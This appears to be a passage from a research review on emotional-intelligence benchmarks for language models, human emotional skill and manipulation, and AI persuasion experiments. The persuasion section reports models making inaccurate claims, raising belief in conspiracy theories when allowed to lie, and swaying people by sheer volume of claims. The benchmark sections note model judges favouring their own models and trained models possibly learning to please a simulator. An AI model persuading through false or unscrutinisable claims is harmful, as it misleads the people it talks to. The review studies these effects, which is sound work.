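| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 1164 | 56% | 1054 |
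| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1150 | 47% | 997 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 891 | 47% | 996 |

GPT-5 came second on the fixed-answer items in both languages, but its replies came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Kimi-k2 was sixth and seventh on the fixed answers and first and second for its replies. When the two models' English replies were compared and the judge picked a winner, it picked Kimi-k2 about 99% of the time. (Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.)

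The replies to one message show the difference in style. A woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home at ten without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply recognized that it hurt her that he had remembered a colleague's occasion but forgotten hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

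Psychologists wrote the judge's instructions, which favour open questions and informal wording and penalise structured lists. An English reply of more than 300 words must be clearly better than a shorter one to draw with it. These rules counteract the judge's bias towards longer replies, but they also build one view of good support into the score. A woman who wanted to know how to raise the subject with her husband might have found GPT-5's reply more helpful.

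The researchers checked seven candidate judges against three psychologists' verdicts on 75 questions. Gemini's agreement with the psychologists was .64 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at .67, but the researchers chose Gemini because its agreement varied less from one criterion to another. All the candidates agreed with the psychologists least about how natural a reply sounded (.33 to .57), which was also the criterion on which GPT-5's replies got their lowest ratings.

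Gemini scored the replies without labels showing which model wrote them, but a model acting as judge can still favour phrasing like its own. Gemini's replies came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so there is no sign of a strong bias towards its own replies.

The fixed answers are debatable too. Models choose from 62 emotions, including resentment, annoyance, irritability, frustration and dissatisfaction, and get no credit for choosing a similar one. In one item, a bride asks the best man, who saw the groom misbehave at the bachelor party, whether he has noticed anything suspicious. The correct answer in the key is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong, though many sensible people would choose it.

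### Does telling models apart show validity?

The researchers say that FACET has high construct validity, "evidenced by its capacity to differentiate between distinct model typologies". To sort the models into types, they put the fixed-answer scores and reply ratings on a common scale, then subtracted each model's fixed-answer score from its reply rating. They called GPT-5, Gemini and Claude "cognitive-dominant" because their differences were negative in both languages. They called Kimi-k2 and GLM, which had positive differences in both, "interactive-dominant". They called Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen "context-dependent" because their results depended on the language.

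Any two sets of scores that disagree will sort models in this way. If chance alone decided whether each difference was positive or negative, about a quarter of the models would have negative differences in both languages, a quarter would have positive differences in both, and half would have one of each. For nine models, that means roughly two, two and five. The actual numbers are three, two and four, so chance could easily have produced the same typology. The four mixed models include Grok 4, which has one difference of each sign, though the researchers don't assign it to a type.

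FACET's scores aren't random, since its fixed-answer scores in the two languages correlate at .87 across the nine models. But the types add no evidence that those scores measure emotional intelligence. A benchmark has to tell models apart to be useful, but almost any measure can do that, including a count of the bullet points in each reply. It would be better evidence if FACET's ratings of replies agreed with the judgments of people who had received such replies, and agreed less with measures of brevity or informality.

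### Simulated users

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, let the conversation develop. A language model plays the user over several turns, and after each reply it updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for how upset the user is and one for the state of the relationship. The 213 test scenes are of four kinds:

- Support: comforting someone after a misfortune.
- Defense: staying firm but warm when a user applies pressure.
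- Repair: rebuilding trust after the model's own mistake.
- Charm: starting a conversation and building rapport.

Each scene sets values for the start, a realistic success and a clear failure. If the user's state improves, the score on each scale is

(final − start) / (success − start)

If a rating gets worse, its score is the fraction of the way it moved toward failure, with a minus sign. Suppose a user starts at 80 for being upset, where 30 is success and 95 is failure, and at 10 for the relationship, where 50 is success and 0 is failure. She ends the conversation calmer, at 55, which is halfway to success (+0.5), but likes the model less, at 5, which is halfway to failure (−0.5). The two cancel out, and the model scores 0. Zhu and colleagues multiply scores by 100 before publishing them.

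Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first among 15 models, with an average score of +23.0. Most models did well at comforting people and building rapport, but all 15 scored below zero on Defense, meaning the simulated user ended up worse off than at the start. In the dialogues the researchers read, some models refused rigidly, while others wrote long, polite replies that missed the user's concern.

To check the simulated user, Qwen3-Max, the researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same role. They also asked people to talk to two unnamed models in the same scene and choose the better one, which gave more than 4,000 judgments. Some of the resulting ranks among the 15 models differ widely:

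| Model | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator ranked its own model eight places higher than the other simulator did. People ranked Qwen3-Max eighth and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ninth, much closer to the other simulator's ranking than to the model's own. This suggests that the simulators favoured their own models. The eight-place gap alone wouldn't prove bias, because the higher rankings could have been accurate.

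With the self-graded models left out, the two simulators' rankings correlate at .93. People's ranking correlates at .82 with Qwen3-Max's and .70 with DeepSeek's. Two small Qwen models that came last in every ranking account for much of this agreement. Without them, the correlations with people fall to about .71 and .52. The simulators' rankings separate weak models from strong ones, but they are a rougher guide to which of several strong models people will prefer.

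People's judgments differ most from the simulators' on Google's models. In the dialogues the researchers sampled, Gemini often used phrases like "let's figure this out together", while Claude sounded more like an outside helper. This difference in style seems to have influenced people's judgments more than the simulators'.

### Training on a simulated user

Zhu and colleagues also used the simulator to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They rewarded the models for improving the simulated user's state, with feedback on every turn as well as on the outcome. The 8B model's score rose from −22.4, the lowest of all, to +22.4, just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 32B model's score rose from +3.4 to +28.7, above every other model tested.

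Their general abilities hardly changed. The 8B model's score fell from 70.0 to 67.9 on competition mathematics and from 59.1 to 58.3 on hard science questions. Its score rose from 86.0 to 87.8 on programming and was almost unchanged on following instructions. The largest drop was 3.7 points, for the 32B model in mathematics, which is about one problem in a set of thirty.

This is better evidence on the overlap with general capability than a correlation across models. Paech's correlation of .97 for the original EQ-Bench left open whether emotional scores could change independently of general capability, and the experiment shows that EIBench's scores can. But it doesn't establish that the trained models became better at handling people, because they may have learned which replies get a good reaction from the simulator.

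With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, the trained 8B model scored +16.6. This was lower than its score with Qwen3-Max, the simulator it had trained on, but far above its original score of −23.7, so the improvement seems to have partly carried over to a different simulator. The shortfall was largest in scenes of comfort and rapport, which suggests that the model had also partly learned the kind of warmth that Qwen3-Max responds well to.

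Both models also improved on EQ-Bench 3, which has different tasks and used Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge. The trained 32B model ranked sixth when the judge scored each model separately, but only twentieth by Elo, which is based on comparisons between models. The judge usually reads full replies when scoring and shortened ones when comparing, so length may explain part of the difference. All these graders are language models, and the published human ranking covers only the 15 original models, so it is unknown whether people would also prefer the trained ones.

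### The people who had the conversations

Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what response they wanted. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics, from debt to dating. The participants marked changes in their emotions and answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it asked a follow-up question and whether they had wanted one. They also wrote the reply they would have liked and compared it with the chatbot's original and a revised version. Eleven newer models then tried to predict the participants' answers from the transcripts.

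Asking people which reply they wanted is target scoring, a method psychologists abandoned in tests of human emotional intelligence. It works better here because people are the best judges of what they wanted.

| Task | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which of two replies the participant preferred (chance is 50%) | Claude Opus 4.7, 65% | Qwen 2.5 72B, 45% |
| Predict what the participant wanted from a reply, yes or no | Mistral Large, 83% | Claude Opus 4.7, 77% |
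| Name the participant's emotions (0 to 1) | GPT-5.5, .14 | Qwen 2.5 72B, .11 |
| Write a reply (0 to 1, graded by Mistral Large) | Claude Opus 4.6, .84 | Qwen 2.5 72B, .69 |

The models never talked to the participants, so AttuneBench mostly tests whether a model can predict what someone wants. The only direct measure of how well the models respond is the grade their drafts get from another model judge, Mistral Large. It ranked its own drafts eighth of eleven, so it didn't obviously favour itself, but its grades correlated no more than .25 with any other measure.

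The grading may also be sensitive to format. In a smaller trial of 25 conversations, Lubrano and colleagues gave the models the participants' psychological profiles. Opus 4.7 became better at predicting the participants' preferences, but the grade for its drafts fell from .84 to .51, probably because of the layout of its output. The researchers sensibly treat these grades as supplementary.

In the preference task, one of the three replies each participant ranked was their own. If participants usually preferred their own reply, a model could do well by spotting the reply that a person wrote. Five of the eleven models did slightly worse than chance at reproducing the participants' rankings, with average rank correlations between −.015 and −.135.

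### Eleven participants and seven conversations

Eleven people are too few to represent users in general, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. The main rankings don't depend on those three alone, since a Claude Opus model predicted preferences best for seven of the eleven participants. But all the participants were native English speakers in the United States, and 119 of the conversations were with one old chatbot, GPT-4o mini.

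The small pool matters most for the finding about mental health. Five participants reported a diagnosis such as anxiety, depression or ADHD. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the models scored .20 at tracking these participants' emotions and .31 for the other six. All eleven models showed this gap, but they were given the same conversations, so the comparison is still between five people and six. A couple of hard-to-read participants could account for much of the difference.

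The list of emotions may partly explain this result. Participants chose from 20 words that included "jittery", "scared" and "determined" but not "sad", "lonely", "angry" or "happy". Someone who felt low had to pick a word like "upset" or "distressed", and a model that correctly identified sadness still had to choose between such words. Lubrano and colleagues also suspect that the list suits participants with these diagnoses less well. The models' overall scores were slightly higher for participants with a diagnosis (52.8 against 51.9 out of 100), so the result doesn't show that models understand them worse in general.

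The researchers also had three annotators make the same predictions for seven of the conversations. The annotators predicted the participants' preferences correctly 50% (no better than chance), 63% and 72% of the time, while the models averaged 54% on those conversations. The sample is too small to show much about how people in general compare with models, and the researchers present it only as a pilot.

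The pilot also happened to test the reliability of the answer key, because one annotator had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. When he annotated it weeks later, he matched 80% of his original yes-or-no answers but only 60% of his original preferences. This is a single conversation, but if other people's preferences are as changeable, no model could score much above 60% on preferences, and Opus 4.7's 65% may be close to the limit.

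### Separate abilities, noise or style?

FACET calls emotional intelligence in models "fragmented", and Lubrano and colleagues say it consists of separable capabilities. If so, one overall score would be misleading. But two scores can also disagree because one is mostly noise, or because one rewards a particular writing style.

Noise explains some of AttuneBench's results. Ten of the eleven models scored between .133 and .141 on naming emotions exactly, and differences between models accounted for 0.3% of the variation in scores. A ranking based on such small differences is close to random, so it would look unrelated to any other ranking. Measurement error may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored essentially zero on identifying what had felt wrong about a disappointing conversation. Random guessing would sometimes have been right, so the cause is more likely a mismatch between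 their answers and the scoring program than a lack of skill.

The contrast between predicting preferences and answering yes-or-no questions is better supported, because the models differ reliably on both. The two Opus models ranked first and second at predicting preferences but had the two lowest scores on the yes-or-no questions. The two tasks may measure different abilities, or the contrast may reflect answering habits, since accuracy on yes-or-no questions depends partly on how readily a model says yes.

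In FACET, noise is unlikely to be the main explanation. Across the nine models, the fixed-answer scores and the reply ratings correlate −.08 in English and −.25 in Chinese. Noise lowers a correlation, and the agreement between languages gives a rough idea of how much. The fixed-answer scores in the two languages correlate .87, and the reply ratings .55. If recognising emotions and responding to them were a single ability measured with that much error, the two kinds of score should correlate about

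√(.87 × .55) = .69

FACET's recognition items and its ratings of replies seem to measure different things. Even allowing for the small sample of nine models, the data are consistent with correlations only up to about .6 in English and .5 in Chinese. The relation looks inverse only because of GPT-5. Without it, both correlations are slightly above zero.

Much of what the reply ratings add is probably information about style. GPT-5's English replies came last for naturalness and for matching the user's tone. But they came second of nine, behind Kimi-k2's, for helping the user regulate an emotion, which is the skill closest to the managing branch of emotional intelligence. In Chinese, they were near the bottom for this too. Giving useful help in a stiff voice is a different fault from being unable to help, and developers can fix the voice fairly easily. Of two later models in EIBench, GPT-5.4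 came third with people and Kimi-K2.6 came tenth. Several human annotators disliked how Kimi-K2.6 sometimes broke off to voice its inner thoughts.

EIBench offers the best evidence that emotional skill in conversation involves separate abilities, because it uses the same simulator and scoring throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first of the 15 models at comforting people but eleventh on Defense, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ninth at comforting and second on Defense. Excluding the simulator's own model, the twelve strongest models' scores on the two kinds of scene correlate at about −.1. This makes sense, because comforting someone mostly takes warmth, whereas the Defense scenes also require the model to disappoint the user.

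### Are users better off?

For a benchmark to have criterion validity, people who talk to higher-scoring models would have to end up better off, for example less distressed or on better terms with their families. There is no such evidence for any of these four benchmarks. The closest is that people's choices in EIBench partly agree with the simulators' scores, but those people were acting out a scene and chose the model that handled it better, not the one that left them better off. Someone in real trouble may also prefer a reply that takes their side to one that would help them.

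AttuneBench had participants rate their mood before and after each conversation. By the researchers' threshold, mood improved in 71 conversations and worsened in 40. But the participants were talking to older chatbots, so these changes can't show whether the eleven tested models' scores predict changes in users' mood. Lubrano and colleagues themselves warn against using high scores to approve a model for mental health care.

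Comparing more models won't easily settle the question. A correlation of .10 to .20 would be satisfactory in a study of people, but with only a dozen models it would be indistinguishable from chance. The models would also differ in many ways besides emotional skill.

An experiment with EIBench's two versions of Qwen3-8B would avoid both problems, because the versions are nearly equal in general ability but score 45 points apart in emotional dialogue. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to one version or the other and, after a month, compare the two groups' mood, loneliness and progress on the problems they had brought up. If the results were the same for both groups, the 45-point gap would reflect a skill at pleasing simulated users that does little for real ones.

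## Are emotionally intelligent people more manipulative?

Emotionally intelligent people are probably not more manipulative on average. People who score higher on measures of emotional intelligence tend to be less cynical and less callous than others. But there is some evidence that emotional skill makes people who are already inclined to mistreat others do it more, just as it makes kind people more helpful.

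Kilduff, Chiaburu and Menges (2010), in *Strategic use of emotional intelligence in organizational settings*, criticized researchers for concentrating on the benefits of EI and argued that people can also use it to serve themselves. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, list the tactics Kilduff and colleagues meant: focusing on strategically important people, hiding or displaying emotions for gain, leading others to mistake the source of a feeling, and controlling emotionally charged information.

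Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014) gives an example from a computer company studied by professor Gideon Kunda. A department manager told a colleague "how excited we all are with what he is doing" while quietly moving the department away from the project, so that the company's founder would blame the colleague when it failed. The manager had to hide one feeling, display another and know what the colleague wanted to hear.

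Kilduff and his co-authors claim that emotionally intelligent people could deceive colleagues well and tend to do so, but being good at deception doesn't imply wanting to deceive.

### Average scores

Most research on the wish to manipulate uses the dark triad, three personality traits that psychologists measure with questionnaires. Machiavellianism is a cynical view of people and a readiness to manipulate them. Psychopathy here means callousness and impulsiveness in the milder forms found in the general population. Narcissism is a grandiose view of oneself and a need for admiration.

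*Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007) found that more Machiavellian people had lower EI, both on performance tests and in self-reports. The researchers also wrote a questionnaire on emotional manipulation, with items such as "I can use my emotional skills to make others feel guilty". More Machiavellian people scored higher on it, but scores were unrelated to EI.

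Miao and colleagues later pooled 38 studies of EI and the dark triad:

| | Correlation with ability EI | Correlation with trait EI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.31 | −.27 | 4,748 |
| Psychopathy | −.21 | −.16 | 5,725 |
| Narcissism | −.10 | .05 | 5,297 |

Neither correlation for narcissism differs significantly from zero, and the correlations for ability EI and trait EI do not differ significantly from each other. Miao and colleagues corrected all the correlations for measurement error, which makes them stronger than the raw ones. Tsirimokou, Richardson and Palaskas (2021), in *Emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism*, pooled 29 results and found a correlation of about −.25 between the two.

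Individual studies vary widely around these averages, partly because they use different questionnaires. The correlation between EI and psychopathy was −.43 in studies that used the Dirty Dozen, a twelve-item questionnaire covering all three traits, and .05 in studies that used the much longer Psychopathic Personality Inventory.

How narcissism relates to emotional intelligence depends on whether people take a test or rate themselves. Denogent, Megías-Robles and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of Dark Triad traits*, gave 222 Spanish students the MSCEIT test and a questionnaire about how well they handle their own feelings. The more narcissistic students scored lower on the test but rated themselves higher, as one might expect of people with an inflated view of themselves. Machiavellianism was not correlated with either measure in this sample.

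Haag, Poirier and Bellinghausen (2024), in *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad*, gave 231 French managers a performance test of emotional intelligence (EI) and sorted them into two groups by their pattern of scores. The group with higher EI was less Machiavellian by 0.30 standard deviations. This difference is small, since a randomly chosen manager from the higher-EI group would be less Machiavellian than one from the other group about 58% of the time. The groups did not differ in psychopathy or narcissism.

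Miao and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a dark side of EI, and suggest that employers could use EI scales to screen out Machiavellian and psychopathic applicants. The first conclusion is right about the average person, but the screening would work badly. If EI and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve and correlate at −.31, more than a quarter of the most Machiavellian 10% of people have above-average EI. An employer who relied on the scales would let through these applicants, who are the ones Kilduff and his co-authors worry about.

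Callous people may still be good at understanding how others feel. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of empathy and the dark triad, found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy consistently share other people's feelings less, while results for understanding those feelings varied more between studies.

### Côté's two studies

The best-known evidence that emotional skill amplifies a person's existing goals comes from Côté, Hideg and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence*. They measured how well people know what to do about an emotion so that a situation turns out well. This knowledge of emotion regulation belongs to the managing branch of EI.

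The first study concerned helpful behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* reports that participants first answered questions about their "moral identity", or how central kindness and compassion are to their sense of who they are. They then played a game in which each person chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People with a stronger moral identity were more generous toward the group, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions.

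In the second study, 252 Canadian employees answered questions about Machiavellianism, such as whether they agreed that "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble". They also reported how they had treated their coworkers, including whether they had ever publicly embarrassed someone at work. The more Machiavellian employees admitted to more mistreatment, and again the link was stronger among those who knew more about emotion regulation.

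The evidence for the helpful side is better, because the researchers observed how people behaved in the game but relied on employees' own reports of how they behaved at work. Publicly embarrassing a colleague is also a strange example of emotional skill, since it is cruel rather than manipulative, and a good manipulator would usually avoid making a scene.

### How skill can amplify harm when the average correlation is negative

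Côté's second result may seem to contradict the meta-analyses, but both can be true. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of whom know a lot about regulating emotions. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Not Machiavellian | 350 people, 2 hurtful acts each per year | 450 people, 1 act each |
| Machiavellian | 150 people, 4 acts each | 50 people, 7 acts each |
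| Average | 2.6 acts | 1.6 acts |

Being Machiavellian adds 2 acts a year for someone with low knowledge (from 2 to 4) and 6 for someone with high knowledge (from 1 to 7). Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. As an equation, with M = 1 for Machiavellian employees, K = 1 for those with high knowledge, and 0 otherwise:

acts = 2 + 2M − K + 4MK

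The last term is the interaction. Without it, a knowledgeable Machiavellian would commit 3 acts a year instead of 7.

In this company, knowledge and Machiavellianism correlate at −.25, the average Tsirimokou and colleagues found, and the knowledgeable employees do less harm on average. But 50 of the 500 knowledgeable employees commit 350 of that group's 800 hurtful acts, and each of the 50 does more harm than an equally Machiavellian colleague who knows less.

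The example also shows why a negative correlation is a poor argument for training. Denogent and colleagues suggest that training in EI might protect against the effects of narcissism. Suppose knowledge caused the differences in the table and the company trained everyone with low knowledge. The 350 ordinary employees would each commit one fewer act, but the 150 Machiavellians would each commit three more, so the total would rise by 100. With few enough Machiavellians or a weak enough interaction, the total would fall, so the size of the interaction matters as well as its existence.

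### Later tests of the interaction

Two later studies looked for the same pattern using Austin and colleagues' questionnaire. In *Is there a "dark intelligence"?* (Nagler, Reiter and colleagues, 2014), 594 people, mostly women in their twenties, rated their own social and emotional skills. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* (Schmitt, Sindermann and colleagues, 2020) instead used a performance test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes the person's state of mind.

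| Study | People | Measure of skill | Traits more strongly linked to harm or manipulation at higher skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côté and colleagues | 252 Canadian employees | Knowledge of emotion regulation | Machiavellianism |
| Nagler and colleagues | 594 adults | Self-ratings | Narcissism, psychopathy |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 130 German women | Recognising emotion in eyes | Narcissism, Machiavellianism (borderline) |
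| Schmitt and colleagues | 68 German men | Same | Psychopathy (borderline) |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 105 Chinese women, 118 Chinese men | Same | None |

The dark trait that interacts with emotional skill differs between studies. Côté's study found an interaction with Machiavellianism, but Nagler and colleagues did not. They tested 18 combinations of a dark trait and a skill. Four were statistically significant, but one of those did not hold up on closer inspection, and the other three each explained 1% or less of the variation in manipulation. With 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one should be significant by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the threshold to .0028 (.05/18), and none of the three meets it. The article gives a p-value of .001 for the strongest, which would pass, but the test statistic printed beside it (F = 7.90) corresponds to about .005.

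In these data, manipulation was far more strongly associated with a person's disposition than with their skill. It correlated .71 with psychopathy, .20 with control over one's emotional displays and −.03 with sensitivity to other people's emotions. Some of the correlation with psychopathy arises because psychologists include manipulating people in their definition of it.

The clearest result in Schmitt's study is for narcissism in German women. Each extra point of narcissism on a five-point scale was associated with 0.19 points more manipulation among women with average scores on the eyes test, and 0.50 points more among women one standard deviation above average. Among women one standard deviation below average, there was no clear relation. The interaction between narcissism and eyes test scores explained 5% of the variation in manipulation, which is a lot for an effect of this kind.

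Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears in Germany but not in China because German culture is more individualistic. This explanation seems premature, because the results for German women and German men also differ. In groups this small, chance could easily produce such differences.

Small samples can hide real interactions too, especially when the measures are imprecise. To test an interaction, researchers multiply two scores together, and the product is less reliable than either score. In Schmitt's German sample, the reliability was .69 for the eyes test and .68 for narcissism. When two measures are nearly uncorrelated, the reliability of their product is roughly

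.69 × .68 = .47

so about half of the variation in the product was noise. The true interactions could therefore be larger than the published ones, if they exist. The doubts about whether EI tests measure emotional skill at all make the size harder still to estimate.

### What people admit to

All the evidence of harm in these studies is self-reported, and emotional skill may affect the reports as well as the behaviour. People can report embarrassing a colleague only if they noticed that the colleague was embarrassed. If all the Machiavellians in the invented company committed seven hurtful acts a year, but the less perceptive ones noticed only four of theirs, a survey would produce the same 4 and 7 as in the table, even though emotional skill had not made anyone crueller.

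Nagler and colleagues treat the manipulation questionnaire as a measure of people's tendency to manipulate, while Schmitt and colleagues describe it as a measure of their ability to. The item about making others feel guilty begins with "I can", so someone who has never done it could truthfully agree. The item also includes the phrase "my emotional skills", so people who think highly of those skills are more likely to agree, which builds in a correlation between the questionnaire and self-rated EI.

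This may help explain the mixed results of *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, which covers 5,687 people. Self-rated emotional intelligence, or trait EI, correlated .10 with Austin's questionnaire. But people with higher trait EI scored slightly lower on a scale about making others feel worse (−.16), which, according to *Associations of the managing the emotions of others MEOS scale with personality*, covers tactics such as criticising and undermining them. They also reported doing much more to improve others' moods (.40), for example by reassuring them, which the meta-analysis calls "prosocial emotional manipulation" but most people would call kindness.

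None of these studies raised anyone's EI to test the effect, an experiment that is easier to run on a language model. They also didn't measure how manipulation affected its targets, so they provide almost no evidence on whether emotionally skilled people succeed at it more often. A skilled manipulator may also need fewer attempts. The manager in Kunda's computer company needed only a compliment, which the colleague might have remembered as encouragement.

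## Is emotional skill what makes language models persuasive?

Studies of emotionally skilled people have rarely measured whether they are better at persuading others. Experiments with language models do measure persuasion, and researchers can have the same model argue a case with statistics to some people and with stories to others. In the largest experiments, models changed political opinions most when they supplied many facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Emotional appeals compare better with factual ones when the aim is to get people to act.

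### How persuasive are models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

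The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back after practising against the model that had beaten them. The table gives changes of opinion in points, relative to the control group:

| Human persuaders | Change they caused | Models' lead over them |
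|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the change had faded five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

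A slightly earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found instead that models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The two findings are compatible because the review's search ended in May 2025 and five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven also compared single written messages, and models are more persuasive in conversation.

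Hölbling and colleagues found that the language model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation between results. That figure is probably too high, since a statistical model with several predictors can fit twelve results well by chance. But the explanation is plausible, because the newer experiments changed both the language model and the format.

### Facts, stories and listening

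The best evidence on what makes models persuasive comes from experiments that change one factor at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values ("moral reframing"), or to draw out the participant's views and listen before arguing ("deep canvassing").

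The researchers also varied the models' size and training, and how much they knew about the participant:

| Change | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to supply facts, compared with the simplest instruction | +2.3 |
| The next-best instruction, compared with the simplest | +1.4 |
| Moral reframing or deep canvassing, compared with the simplest | Below zero |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 |
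| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |

Personalisation, the factor that has caused the most public worry, had little effect on persuasion. The models received each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, education and politics. No method of using this information added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

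Moral reframing and deep canvassing come closest to emotional skill, because both require finding out what the other person cares about. Both made the models less persuasive. One likely reason is that conversations averaged only seven turns, so a model that spent three of them asking questions had fewer turns left to argue.

Warmth may still help a model persuade people. Chatbots are usually polite and attentive whatever their instructions, so the experiment compared ordinary warmth with extra effort to build rapport. A rude or obtuse model might have persuaded hardly anyone, however many facts it had. Perhaps a persuader needs emotional skill only up to a point, and nearly all current models have already reached that point.

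The evidence on human persuaders is similar. In 71% of the human conversations in the debater experiments, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

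### Counting claims

The researchers counted fact-checkable claims to find out why the instruction to supply facts worked. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of opinion change. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions in the 2025 experiments.

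This is still a correlation, and a model that makes more claims may also sound more confident or better organised. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in the debater experiments by holding the models to the debaters' length and pace. The models normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Their effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, and they only tied with the coached debaters.

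However, the limits affected rapport as well as the supply of facts. Participants' ratings of how well the models understood them fell by about 7 points out of 100, while their ratings of the models' arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of losing information from those of losing rapport.

The number of claims also doesn't explain why the coached debaters did so well. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, to between four and five. The slowed-down models made more than twice as many claims and were no more persuasive. The debaters may have picked better arguments, or their manner may have helped. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models making the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance. But when they left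 out the slowed-down models, people came out 0.9 points less persuasive, so any advantage from being human was small.

False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, but no better. Across the conditions in the debater experiments, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of .05). In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

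Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because the truth is mostly on one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. They became much worse at promoting the theories when told to use only accurate information. They could still be friendly under that instruction, so misleading evidence probably accounted for much of their earlier success in promoting the theories.

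Participants in these conversations also had more rapport with the models that promoted conspiracies, finding them more collaborative than the models that argued against them. But arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are ordinary persuasion. The third is less respectable, because the listener is reacting to the length of the list rather than its content. Rational persuasion has to hold up when the listener scrutinises it, and nobody can scrutinise 37 claims in the quarter of an hour or so that these conversations lasted.

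### "I understand your perspective"

Even fairly weak chatbots express understanding without being asked to. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used political posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The posts and replies date from before 2016, so people wrote all of them. The researchers had Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 answer the same posts, and used a program to label what each reply did socially, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or expressing trust.

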